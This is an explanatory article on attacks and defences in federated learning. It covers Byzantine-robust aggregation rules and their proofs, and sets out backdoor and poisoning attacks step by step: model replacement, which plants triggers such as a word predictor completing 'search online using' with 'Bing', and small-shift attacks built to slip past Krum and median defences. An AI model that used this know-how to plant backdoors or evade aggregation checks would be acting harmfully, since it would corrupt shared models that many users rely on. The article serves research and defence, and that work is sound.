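# Byzantine-Robust and Attack-Specific Defences in Federated Learning, and Why the Defender Cannot Know the Attack in Advance

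## Federated learning, malicious clients and the two aims of an attack

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, without any of them sharing that data. Each party, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting change to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A central server combines these changes into a single global model. This helps privacy, but it also gives anyone who controls a client a way to influence how the shared model behaves. Researchers have designed three broad kinds of defence. Byzantine-robust rules are meant to limit the harm a minority of clients can do, whatever they send. Attack-specific defences rely on some property of one attack or family of attacks. General backdoor defences are meant to catch many kinds of hidden malfunction. Whoever runs the server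 has to choose among them, usually without knowing whether there is an attacker or what the attacker intends.

Federated learning comes from Google. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) was written with phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is good training data that they may not want in a data centre. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists systems now in use, including next-word and emoji prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, the personalisation of Apple's Siri, and credit rating for small firms at WeBank, a Chinese bank. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes rapid uptake in finance, healthcare, smart cities and the Internet of Things. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) named the two main settings "cross-device",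 where the clients are phones or similar devices and may number in the millions, and "cross-silo", where they are a few organisations such as hospitals or banks.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. In round $t$:

1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends each of them the current global model, whose parameters form a long vector $w_t$.
2. Each selected client $k$ starts from $w_t$, trains on its own data, usually for several passes, and arrives at its own version of the model, $w_t^k$.
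3. The client sends the server the difference, $\Delta_k = w_t^k - w_t$. This is its update.
4. The server combines the updates into one and adds the result to the global model.

The simplest way to combine updates is to average them. McMahan and colleagues weight each client by how much data it holds. If client $k$ has $m_k$ training examples and the selected clients have $m$ between them, the new model is

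$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{m_k}{m}\,\Delta_k .$$

They call the procedure Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. They write it as an average of the clients' models rather than of their updates, which is equivalent because the weights add up to one. Step 2 uses several local passes because phones compute quickly but upload slowly. With several passes, training needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than when each client took a single step per round.

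An aggregation rule is any function that turns many updates into one. When Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues looked at production systems in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), plain averaging was the only rule in use. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) still describes it as the most widely used.

### What reaches the server, and why honest updates differ

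The server receives clients' updates and some bookkeeping information, such as which client took part in which round. It never receives the training data, which federated learning is designed to keep with the clients, and it cannot observe the training, which runs on the clients' own hardware. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, pointed out that existing frameworks did not check that a client had trained correctly. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn only the combined result. This prevents the server from inspecting any one client's update, which most defences in the research literature assume it can do.

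Even where the server sees individual updates, it cannot expect the honest ones to agree. Data are independent and identically distributed, or IID, when every example is a separate draw from the same source. Data on phones are not IID, because one person writes in slang and another in business English, and some people type far more than others. McMahan and colleagues compare $f(w)$, the model's average error over everybody's data, with $F_k(w)$, its average error over client $k$'s data. If each client held a random sample of the whole, $F_k(w)$ would equal $f(w)$ in expectation, but in the non-IID case $F_k$ can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of $f$. Each client trains to reduce its own $F_k$, so clients with different data pull the parameters in different directions even when none of them is malicious.

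Experimenters usually imitate this by splitting a standard dataset unevenly among clients. They draw each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over proportions. Smaller values of its parameter $\alpha$ make the mixes more uneven. Zhang and colleagues use 0.5, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues use 0.9. A server that discarded every unusual update would in practice discard the clients with unusual data, whose contribution is a large part of the reason for federated training.

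### Byzantine clients

A client that may send anything at all is called Byzantine, after an older problem in distributed computing. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) asked how a computer system can keep working when some of its components pass conflicting information to the others. They described the problem through a story in which several divisions of the Byzantine army camp outside an enemy city. The generals can communicate only by messenger and must agree on a common plan, but some of them may be traitors, who "may do anything they wish". The goal is a procedure under which all the loyal generals adopt the same plan and a small number of traitors cannot make it a bad one.

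In federated learning a single server combines the clients' updates, so reaching agreement is not the difficulty. The other requirement of the Byzantine generals problem still applies: a few traitors must not be able to cause a bad plan. Lamport and colleagues met it by combining the generals' reports robustly, using a majority vote or, for ordered values, the median. Their best-known result, that more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal when messages are unsigned, arises because a traitor can tell different generals different things, which a client reporting to a single server cannot do.

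Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, brought the idea into model training. Their Byzantine worker sends an arbitrary vector in place of an honest update. The cause may be just a stalled process, but they assume the worst case, in which Byzantine workers know the aggregation rule, know what the other workers have sent, and can collude.

Suppose five equally weighted clients each send a value for one parameter, and the server averages them. Four honest clients send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and the fifth sends 100. The mean is 104 divided by 5, or 20.8, whereas the honest clients alone would have produced 1.0. The attacker can also choose the exact result. To make the mean −3, the fifth client sends −19, which brings the total from 4.0 to −15. Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single Byzantine client can do this with vectors of any length and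 any weighted average in which every client has some weight, by cancelling what the others sent and substituting the result it wants.

Unlike the mean, the median of the five values stays at 1.0 whether the fifth client sends 100, −19 or anything else. As long as fewer than half the clients are Byzantine, the median always lies within the range of values that honest clients sent. Byzantine-robust aggregation rules build on ideas like this. With non-IID data, however, the median can also ignore an honest client whose data are unusual. If the fifth client is honest and sends 3.0, the mean moves to 1.4 but the median stays at 1.0.

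An attacker could also send 1.1, which looks like everyone else's update. Whether such a small change is useful depends on the attacker's aim.

### Two aims

An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, and the attacker does not care which mistakes the model makes. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that a defender cannot distinguish such an attack from a Byzantine failure, in which a fault accidentally corrupts the updates.

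A backdoor attack makes a model err in the way the attacker wants on inputs with a chosen feature, called the trigger, while leaving its ordinary behaviour intact. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained image classifiers that labelled green cars as birds, and word predictors that completed the phrase "search online using" with "Bing". Some triggers are artificial, such as a patch of pixels added to the picture. Others, such as the colour of the car, are already in the scene, so the attacker does not need to alter the input. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) uses changes such as sunglasses on a face, on the grounds that the synthetic patches in most experiments are unlikely to appear in practice.

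Researchers in this field use terms inconsistently. "Targeted attack" sometimes means a backdoor and sometimes an attempt to degrade the model's accuracy on one class of inputs without a trigger. Zhang and colleagues, like many others, use "Byzantine attack" for attempts to disrupt training, which is the untargeted aim. Strictly, "Byzantine" describes what a client may send, whatever its aim, so a client that plants a backdoor is also Byzantine.

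### Two means

An attacker can pursue either aim by data poisoning or model poisoning. In data poisoning, the malicious client corrupts its own training data and then trains as instructed. In model poisoning, it tampers with the training procedure or the finished update.

The usual example of untargeted data poisoning is label flipping. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, the client relabels every 0 as a 9, every 1 as an 8, and so on, then trains on the false labels. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) found in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* that mislabelled data alone could cause substantial drops in accuracy even when few clients were malicious, although their attackers targeted particular classes rather than all of them. The simplest form of untargeted model poisoning is sign flipping, in which the client computes an honest update and multiplies it by a negative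 number, so that the model moves away from what it should learn.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested refined versions of label flipping and model poisoning against plain averaging. Their model-poisoning client uses gradient ascent to make the global model worse, then adjusts the size of its update to pass whatever check the server applies. On FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, label flipping by 0.1% of clients reduced accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4%. Model poisoning reduced it to 73.4% with a tenth as many clients.

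They find their results reassuring on the whole. Earlier papers had assumed that an attacker might control a quarter of the clients, which would mean 250 million phones for an app like Gboard, with about a billion installations. At realistic shares, they argue, even plain averaging holds up well. A ten-point fall is not negligible, but their argument has merit. It is also consistent with the proof that one client can set an average to any value, because that client must first be selected for the round. If a server draws 100 clients at a time and 0.01% are malicious, an attacker is selected in about one round in a hundred, and honest clients have the other ninety-nine to undo the damage.

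Rarity is less of a comfort against backdoors. Take data poisoning first. A malicious client stamps a pixel pattern on some of its training images, labels them "bird", and trains as usual. Bagdasaryan and colleagues did this with 5 images in each batch of 64 and got nowhere, because averaging with honest updates cancelled most of the effect. Their alternative, model replacement, is a form of model poisoning. The attacker first trains a complete backdoored model $X$, which still does the main task well. Late in training the honest updates roughly cancel one another out, so with $n$ equally weighted clients in the round the attacker sends $n(X - w_t)$, and the average becomes

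$$w_{t+1} \approx w_t + \frac{1}{n}\cdot n\,(X - w_t) = X .$$

The server has replaced its own model with the attacker's. This is the −19 trick applied to millions of parameters at once. In the experiments, the averaging rule also included a server-side learning rate, and the multiplier was 100. Because the attacker both trains $X$ on triggered data and scales the update, Zhang and colleagues class the method as a hybrid.

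With the car and word-prediction triggers, a single malicious client selected for a single round immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to nearly 100%, and the backdoor faded only gradually. Accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall. When attackers could take part repeatedly, model replacement with 1% of clients malicious worked as well on the image task as data poisoning with 20%. On word prediction, 8 malicious clients out of 80,000 were enough to make the backdoor work half the time, while data poisoning needed at least 400.

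### Measuring the damage

Nearly every experiment on these attacks reports main-task accuracy and attack success rate. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right. An untargeted attacker wants to lower it, while a backdoor attacker wants to keep it unchanged. Attack success rate, which some papers call backdoor accuracy, is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output.

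A backdoor attack can have a success rate above zero even when it has failed completely. Many experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten equally large classes, one of which is birds. Suppose the attacker's chosen output is "bird" and the experimenter stamps the trigger on every test picture. A model that guessed at random would output "bird" one time in ten. So would an accurate model with no backdoor, because it ignores the trigger and a tenth of the pictures are birds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the success rate of the pixel-pattern backdoor stayed at 10% under data poisoning, which they rightly treated as chance.

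A clean model's baseline attack success rate depends on which test pictures are counted. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) counts only pictures that do not already belong to the target class. A clean model's rate is then how often it mistakes those pictures for the target class, which is how the paper's defence can average 1.51% while main-task accuracy is 94.84%. The green-car test contains only cars, so a clean model should also score close to zero there. A success rate of 10% can therefore mean no backdoor in one paper and a partly working one in another.

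Anyone with labelled test data can compute main-task accuracy. Computing the attack success rate also requires the trigger, which researchers have because they planted the backdoor. The operator of a real server does not have the trigger, and a well-made backdoored model scores about the same as a clean one on ordinary test data.

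## What Byzantine robustness guarantees, and on what conditions

A Byzantine-robust rule is meant to keep each round's combined update close to the average of the honest updates, and researchers have proved that several rules do this. The proofs hold whatever the malicious clients send, but only if there are few enough malicious clients and the honest updates don't differ too much. Here $n$ is the number of clients in a round and $f$ is the number of malicious clients among them.

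### Rules that compare clients with one another

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, picks out one client's update that has many close neighbours. The server

1. measures the squared distance between every pair of updates;
2. gives each client a score, which is the sum of the squared distances from its update to the $n-f-2$ nearest others;
3. adopts the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

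Krum counts only near neighbours in its score because two malicious clients could together defeat a score that covered all the other updates. One would send an enormous update, dragging the average of all the updates far away from the honest ones. The other would send exactly that average, which has the smallest total squared distance to all the updates. Under Krum, a malicious update can still be selected, but only if it scores at least as well as every honest update, and Blanchard and colleagues show that this forces it to lie near them. Their proof requires $2f+2<n$.

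*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean, which treat each parameter separately. For the median, the server sorts the $n$ values that clients sent for a parameter and takes the middle one. For the trimmed mean, it drops a fixed number of the largest values and the same number of the smallest, then averages the rest. The number dropped at each end should be at least $f$.

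In the earlier five-client example, four honest clients sent 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0. With $f=1$, Krum counts two neighbours for each client. If the fifth client sends 100, the clients at 1.0 score 0.01, those at 1.1 and 0.9 score 0.02, and the fifth scores about 19,582. The rules give these results:

| Fifth client sends | Mean | Krum | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (malicious) | 20.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.03 |
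| −19 (malicious) | −3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| 3.0 (honest, unusual data) | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.03 |

All three robust rules hold steady against the attacks, and all three more or less ignore the honest client in the last row.

When every client draws its data from the same source, ignoring outliers costs little. Suppose each client holds $m$ examples, and the error surface is a single bowl (in technical terms, the loss is strongly convex). Yin and colleagues proved that the trimmed mean then learns the parameters with an error of order

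$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}},$$

and that no method can do better, apart from logarithmic factors and the dependence on the number of parameters. The second term is the ordinary error of learning from $nm$ examples, and it shrinks as clients join. The first is the price of the malicious clients. Recruiting more clients does not lower it if the malicious share stays the same. The median has a further term of order $1/m$.

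### A common definition

Early papers each proved a different property. Blanchard and colleagues required the combined update to point, on average, in roughly the direction of the true gradient, the vector of the error's slopes with respect to each parameter. Their proof for Krum holds only while honest updates vary little relative to the gradient's length. With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, the standard deviation of an honest update must be less than about a twentieth of that length. As training approaches its goal, the gradient shrinks towards zero but the noise in the updates generally does not, so the condition eventually fails.

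Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, proposed the definition that most recent theory uses. Let $A$ be an aggregation rule and $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_n$ the updates. The rule is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for every possible list of updates and every group $S$ of $n-f$ clients,

$$\left\|A(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_n)-\bar\Delta_S\right\|^2\;\le\;\kappa\cdot\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\left\|\Delta_i-\bar\Delta_S\right\|^2 ,$$

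where $\bar\Delta_S$ is the group's mean. In words, the squared distance between the output and the group's mean is at most $\kappa$ times the group's average squared distance from its own mean. The inequality has to hold for every group because the server does not know which group is the honest one. Since it also has to hold for every list of updates, it covers anything a malicious client could send, including messages that several clients devise together after seeing all the honest updates.

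In the five-client example, the four honest clients have mean 1.0 and average squared distance 0.005 from that mean. When the fifth client sends 100, the trimmed mean differs from the honest mean by 0.033, and the square of this error is 0.22 times the average squared distance. Plain averaging has an error of 19.8, which the fifth client can increase without limit by sending larger values, so no finite $\kappa$ holds for plain averaging.

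The tolerance on the right-hand side grows with the disagreement among the honest clients. If they all send the same update, the output must equal it, but if their updates differ widely, the output can be far from their mean and still satisfy the definition.

No rule can make $\kappa$ as small as one likes. Suppose four clients send 0 and one sends 1. Perhaps the client that sent 1 is malicious. The honest group is then unanimous, so the rule must output 0. But perhaps one of the zeros is malicious, and the honest clients sent 0, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.25, so an output of 0 has a squared error of 0.0625, against an average squared distance of 0.1875. That makes $\kappa$ at least one third. The same argument for any $n$ and $f$ gives

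$$\kappa\ge\frac{f}{n-2f},$$

which grows without limit as $f$ approaches half of $n$. At half, the server may face two camps of equal size with nothing in the updates to show which is honest, so every rule that relies on the updates alone needs $f<n/2$.

*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) lists the constants that Allouah and colleagues proved for the familiar rules. For $n=100$ and $f=10$, the trimmed mean is robust with $\kappa=0.84$, the median with 5.1 and Krum with 6.75, compared with the limit of 0.125. The values for the three rules are upper bounds, so a rule's actual $\kappa$ may be closer to the limit.

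Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, therefore defined $\kappa^*$, the smallest $\kappa$ for which a given rule satisfies the inequality. With the same 100 clients, they showed that Krum's $\kappa^*$ lies between 1.2 and 6.6, where earlier work had placed it between 0.125 and 6.75. They also gave the first proof of robustness for Multi-Krum, which averages the updates with the lowest scores and which practitioners had long preferred. When it averages $n-f$ updates, its $\kappa^*$ lies between 0.5 and 2.6. This range overlaps with Krum's, so the bounds do not prove that Multi-Krum has the better worst case at these numbers, although it does better in experiments. The trimmed mean does have a better worst case than Krum here, because its upper bound of 0.84 is below Krum's lower bound of 1.2. Finding the exact coefficients of the median and the trimmed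 mean is still an open problem.

### The error that different data leave

A bound on one round's error matters because of what it implies for the finished model. Let $\mathcal{L}_H(w)$ be the average error of a model with parameters $w$ on the honest clients' data. Suppose that, at every $w$, the honest clients' gradients have an average squared distance of at most $G^2$ from their mean. $G^2$ therefore measures how different the clients' data are. Allouah and colleagues consider a simple form of training in which each client computes one gradient per round on all its data. After $T$ rounds with an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule, the resulting model $\hat w$ satisfies

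$$\left\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\hat w)\right\|^2\le 4\kappa G^2+\frac{4L\left(\mathcal{L}_H(w_0)-\mathcal{L}^*\right)}{T}.$$

Here $L$ limits how sharply the gradient can change, $w_0$ is the starting model and $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest achievable error. A gradient of zero would mean that no small change to the parameters could improve the model. More training shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged.

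This floor is zero if all clients have the same data. Otherwise no algorithm can remove it, because a malicious client can behave exactly like an honest client with unusual data. Earlier work showed that any method leaves a worst-case error of at least order $(f/n)G^2$. The trimmed mean achieves that order as long as $f$ is not close to $n/2$, but the median and Krum do not, because their $\kappa$ stays above a constant even when $f/n$ is very small.

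Allouah and colleagues' remedy is nearest neighbour mixing. Before applying a rule, the server replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, counting itself. Every update then resembles the honest average more closely. They prove that this changes a rule's coefficient from $\kappa$ to at most

$$\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1).$$

With one malicious client in 100, mixing lowers Krum's guaranteed coefficient from 6.1 to 0.57. With ten, the guaranteed coefficient is 6.9 with mixing, slightly worse than the 6.75 without it, so there is no theoretical reason to use mixing at that share.

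The experiments are more favourable. Allouah and colleagues trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 17 clients, 4 of them malicious, and a very uneven split of the data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1). They ran five attacks and recorded the best accuracy each rule reached during training. Under the attack that damaged each rule most, accuracy was 10% for Krum (chance level for ten digits), 19% for the median and 27% for the trimmed mean. Mixing raised these worst-case figures to 70%, 75% and 79%. Plain averaging without malicious clients reached 98%, so even the best of the three combinations lost about 19 points, although the number of malicious clients was well within the theoretical limit.

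Honest updates can also be too dissimilar when all clients draw on the same data source. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) made an unbalanced version of MNIST in which half the examples belonged to one class, a quarter to a second, and so on. They divided it at random among 16 honest clients, each computing gradients from one example at a time. The trimmed mean was not limited to 75% accuracy, but rules based on the median never exceeded it. They learned only the two most common classes because gradients from the other eight always looked like outliers.

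### How many malicious clients to allow for

Krum and the trimmed mean both need a value for $f$, which a real server has to guess. Chen and colleagues worked out what happens when this guess, $\hat f$, is wrong.

If $\hat f$ is too low, the damage can be unlimited. Suppose two of the five clients send 100 and the other three send 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, while the server trims only one value from each end. The server then averages 1.0, 1.1 and 100 and gets about 34. Chen and colleagues prove that when $\hat f$ is too low, there are training problems on which the model's error grows without bound, whatever the starting point and step size.

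If $\hat f$ is too high, training still converges, but to a worse model. The best possible $\kappa$ is then proportional to

$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f},$$

and the floor under the error is proportional to this quantity times $G^2$. The proof needs no attack. In it, all the clients behave honestly but $\hat f$ of them have different data from the rest, and a rule built to withstand $\hat f$ malicious clients is obliged to leave them out.

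Their experiment put figures on both mistakes. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients and the trimmed mean, either with no malicious clients or with four that sent random noise. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Guess $\hat f$ | $f=0$, very uneven data | $f=0$, similar data | $f=4$, very uneven data | $f=4$, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
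| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

Allowing for seven attackers who do not exist loses about two points when clients have similar data, but 22 points when their data is very uneven. Underestimating the number of attackers by one is ruinous in both cases, at least when the attackers send large random noise. A less extreme attack would do less harm when it got past the trimming, so these results may overstate the harm of guessing too low.

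Random selection makes the guess harder, because even a defender who knew the overall share of malicious clients would not know how many the server had drawn in a given round. If a tenth of a very large pool is malicious and the server draws 20 clients, it will draw two malicious ones on average, but five or more in about one round in 23. A server set up to tolerate four would be unprotected in those rounds, and one such round can be enough to wreck the model.

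Some newer rules do not need an estimate of $f$. Shome and Eiers (2026), in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, run every update through a lossy compressor, which discards detail to save space, and measure how the update changes. The server then takes a weighted median, giving more weight to updates whose changes resemble those of the majority. In tests with 9 malicious clients out of 25, six attacks and three datasets, the method was the most accurate in 7 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset and within 1.7 percentage points of the best in the others. It still requires a majority of honest clients. The tests covered only untargeted attacks and gave all clients data from the same distribution, so they did not include the uneven data that make a wrong estimate of $f$ most harmful.

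### Small shifts that add up

Attackers soon found that they could do harm without sending anything extreme. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example in which three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with mean 0.1, and two malicious clients send −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1. An honest client sent that value, as the theory guarantees, but it has the opposite sign to the honest mean, so the server moves this parameter in the wrong direction.

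For whole updates, the equivalent of a wrong sign is a negative inner product between the combined update and the honest mean. The two vectors then point more than 90 degrees apart, and a small step along the combined update makes the model worse. Inner product manipulation attacks aim for this result. According to Zhang and colleagues, they exploit the fact that most robust rules limit the combined update's distance from the honest mean but not its direction. If the permitted distance is shorter than the honest mean itself, the inner product stays positive. When the honest updates are noisy and their mean is short, the permitted distance can exceed the mean's length, and the inner product can be negative.

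The malicious clients all send the honest mean multiplied by a small negative number. Krum is especially vulnerable to this attack because the malicious updates are identical. Suppose there are $f$ malicious clients and $f+3$ honest ones. Krum then scores each update by its distances to its $f+1$ nearest neighbours. A malicious update has $f-1$ copies at distance zero, so only two of the neighbours counted are honest, while an honest update differs from all $f+1$ of its neighbours by ordinary noise. Once $f$ is large enough, the malicious update has the lower score, so Krum selects it. *Fall of Empires* proves that Krum fails in this way when the malicious clients make up just under half of the total.

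A second attack from the same year, A Little Is Enough, targets the median. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the malicious clients estimate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest values for each parameter, then all send the same value, either $\mu-z\sigma$ or $\mu+z\sigma$. They choose $z$ so that enough honest values will, by chance, lie even further out. With 25 clients, 5 of them malicious, the median is the thirteenth value. The attackers need eight of the 20 honest values to lie beyond theirs, so that the thirteenth value from that end is malicious. If the honest values follow a bell curve, this happens at $z\approx0.25$.

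The median has moved by a quarter of a standard deviation, and nothing in the server's data looks unusual. The squared error is 0.06 times the honest spread, while no rule can guarantee an error below a third of that spread with these numbers of clients, so the attack does not violate $(f,\kappa)$-robustness. The harm builds up over repeated rounds because the attackers can push the same way every time, while the honest clients' noise points in a different direction each round and largely cancels out.

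Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no rule without memory can cope with this. Their result covers every method whose output would stay the same if someone shuffled the clients' identities in each round, which includes Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. For any such method there is a problem, with a single-bowl error surface and identically distributed data, on which the remaining error is at least of order

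$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

however long training lasts. Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of an honest client's gradient and $\mu$ is now the curvature of the bowl. A flatter bowl means a larger error.

Their reply is to have each client send a running average of its gradients, known as momentum. In each round client $i$ computes a new gradient $g_i$, updates its average by

$$m_i\leftarrow(1-\beta)\,g_i+\beta\,m_i ,$$

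and sends $m_i$. With $\beta=0.9$ this is roughly an average over the last ten rounds, and the variance of the honest clients' messages falls about tenfold. The attackers' push does not average out, because it is the same each time. They must either shrink it to stay within the narrower honest range or become conspicuous.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that momentum restores convergence when the server combines it with a suitable rule. The average squared gradient over $T$ rounds then falls in proportion to

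$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac1n+\frac fn\right)},$$

which goes to zero as $T$ grows. The rule they supply is centred clipping. The server starts from the previous round's combined update, measures how far each client's message lies from it, shortens any difference longer than a set limit, and moves by the average of the results. One client can therefore shift the outcome by no more than the limit divided by $n$. The proof for this rule covers a malicious share of up to 10%. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with larger shares, momentum generally helped every rule they tested against both small-shift attacks.

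The proof requires the same clients to be malicious in every round. If an attacker could control different clients each round, past behaviour would carry no information, and the lower bound for rules without memory would apply to every algorithm. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, which is easier for a group of hospitals than for an app with a billion installations. Momentum also requires clients to take part often enough to have a recent history to average.

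Momentum does not help with differences in the data either. It averages away the noise from a client's random choice of examples, but a client whose data are unusual sends unusual updates in every round. In the analysis by Allouah and colleagues, training with momentum still has an error floor proportional to $\kappa G^2$. Their MNIST experiments used momentum with $\beta=0.9$, yet Krum reached only 10% accuracy under the A Little Is Enough attack. Small shifts are still a problem for current defences. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) reports getting them past eight defences, even though each malicious client worked alone and saw nobody else's updates.

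### A clean dataset at the server

All these rules depend on an honest majority, because the updates are the only evidence the server has. FLTrust, by Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gives it some evidence of its own. The server's operator collects a small set of clean examples, the root dataset, and in each round the server trains on it as if it were a client. The result is a reference update $\Delta_0$. The server then

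1. computes the cosine of the angle between each client's update and $\Delta_0$, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for the opposite one;
2. uses this as the client's trust score, $\mathrm{TS}_i$, replacing negative values with zero;
3. rescales every update to the length of $\Delta_0$;
4. averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score.

As a formula, the combined update is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_j \mathrm{TS}_j}\sum_i \mathrm{TS}_i\,\frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_i\|}\,\Delta_i .$$

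If the server's own update in the five-client example were 1.0, the server would count a client's update of 100 as 1.0 and ignore an update of −19.

With FLTrust, the server does not have to estimate $f$, and malicious clients can outnumber honest ones. In one test on a version of MNIST, the server had fewer than 100 root examples and 60% of clients were malicious. An attack that Cao and colleagues designed specifically against FLTrust left its error rate at 4%, the same as plain averaging without any attack. An attack designed against Krum raised Krum's error rate from 10% to 90%.

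Cao and colleagues also prove that the distance between the learned model and the best one stays bounded for any number of malicious clients. To prove this, they assume that the error surface is a single bowl and that the root dataset and every client's data come from the same distribution. Part of the bound grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to root examples, so the bound is too loose to guarantee much for a large neural network and a hundred root examples. The evidence for FLTrust in that setting comes from experiments, which indicate that it works as long as the root data do not differ too much from the clients' data overall.

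Mouri and colleagues accept that a root dataset can help but object that it breaks a basic principle of federated learning, under which the server stores no client data. This objection is stronger for hospitals, where realistic examples are patients' records, than for operators that can produce the examples themselves. Cao and colleagues point out that Google, for example, had its employees type with Gboard to create such data.

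In *Bant* (AAAI 2026), Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues criticise the proof for FLTrust because it assumes identically distributed data, although the method is meant for federated learning. In their method, the server also holds a small dataset, but uses it to test each update directly. The server calculates how much following each client alone would reduce the error on those data, and gives more weight to clients whose updates reduce it more. A client whose update would raise the error gets no weight in that round. The weights partly carry over between rounds, so that an honest client does not lose all its influence after one unlucky batch.

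Their proof requires only one honest client in each round, and the set of malicious clients may change over time. The guarantee weakens with fewer honest clients, because one term in the bound is proportional to $n$ divided by the smallest number of honest clients in any round. That term shrinks with further training, but two others do not. One reflects how well the server's small dataset represents the distribution it came from, so a larger sample reduces it. The other reflects how far the honest clients' data differ from one another, and it remains however much data the server collects.

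## Why a Byzantine-robust rule can let a backdoor through

The guarantees for Krum, the trimmed mean and similar rules hold whatever the malicious clients send, including backdoored updates. These rules keep some backdoors out, but their guarantees are weaker than the word "Byzantine" suggests.

### Two senses of "Byzantine"

The original, broad sense of "Byzantine" includes clients that plant backdoors. The overview *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (2019) uses the word in this sense, for nodes that may bias the result arbitrarily, unlike crashed nodes, which stop responding.

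Much of the literature on federated learning, however, reserves the word "Byzantine" for untargeted attacks. Lyu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning*, give the Byzantine attack as their example of an untargeted attack and the backdoor as their example of a targeted one. Some texts define the word broadly but then use it narrowly. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* calls an attack Byzantine if the adversary can make a process produce any output, which would include a backdoored update, yet it concludes that Byzantine attacks are "worst-case untargeted attacks". *Power to the Clients* (2025) likewise defines Byzantine clients as those that deviate arbitrarily from the protocol, but reviews Byzantine and backdoor attacks as separate categories.

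The ambiguity can make a defence sound more general than it is, because researchers may prove a result in the broad sense and test it in the narrow one. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026), for example, tests the trimmed mean and the median with 10% or 20% of the machines corrupted, under attacks such as random noise or the true gradient multiplied by −5. The experiments measure how close the trained model comes to one fitted on all the data in one place. This is a reasonable test of statistical accuracy, but it doesn't measure resistance to backdoors. Research on Byzantine robustness and research on backdoors had become more separate. Lyu and colleagues complained that nobody had ever tested Krum, the median or the trimmed mean against backdoors, although Bagdasaryan and colleagues had tried Krum in 2018.

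### The argument from rare inputs

Even in the broad sense, a Byzantine-robust rule can meet its guarantee and still let a backdoor in. The argument has three steps:

1. The guarantee concerns the honest clients' average update, or the finished model's average error on their data.
2. A backdoor changes the model's output on inputs with the trigger, which honest data hardly contain.
3. The backdoor therefore adds almost nothing to the average error, so a model that carries it can satisfy the guarantee.

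The attacker's objective makes the gap plain. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, write it as a sum of two errors, which the attacker tries to minimise together:

$$\min_w\;\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell(w;x,y)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}\ell\big(w;\varphi(x),\tau(y)\big).$$

Here $D$ is the set of ordinary examples, $D_p$ is the set of examples to poison, $\varphi$ adds the trigger to an input unless it is already there, $\tau$ replaces the label with the attacker's choice, and $\ell$ is the error on one example. The guarantee concerns only the first sum, which the attacker also wants to keep small.

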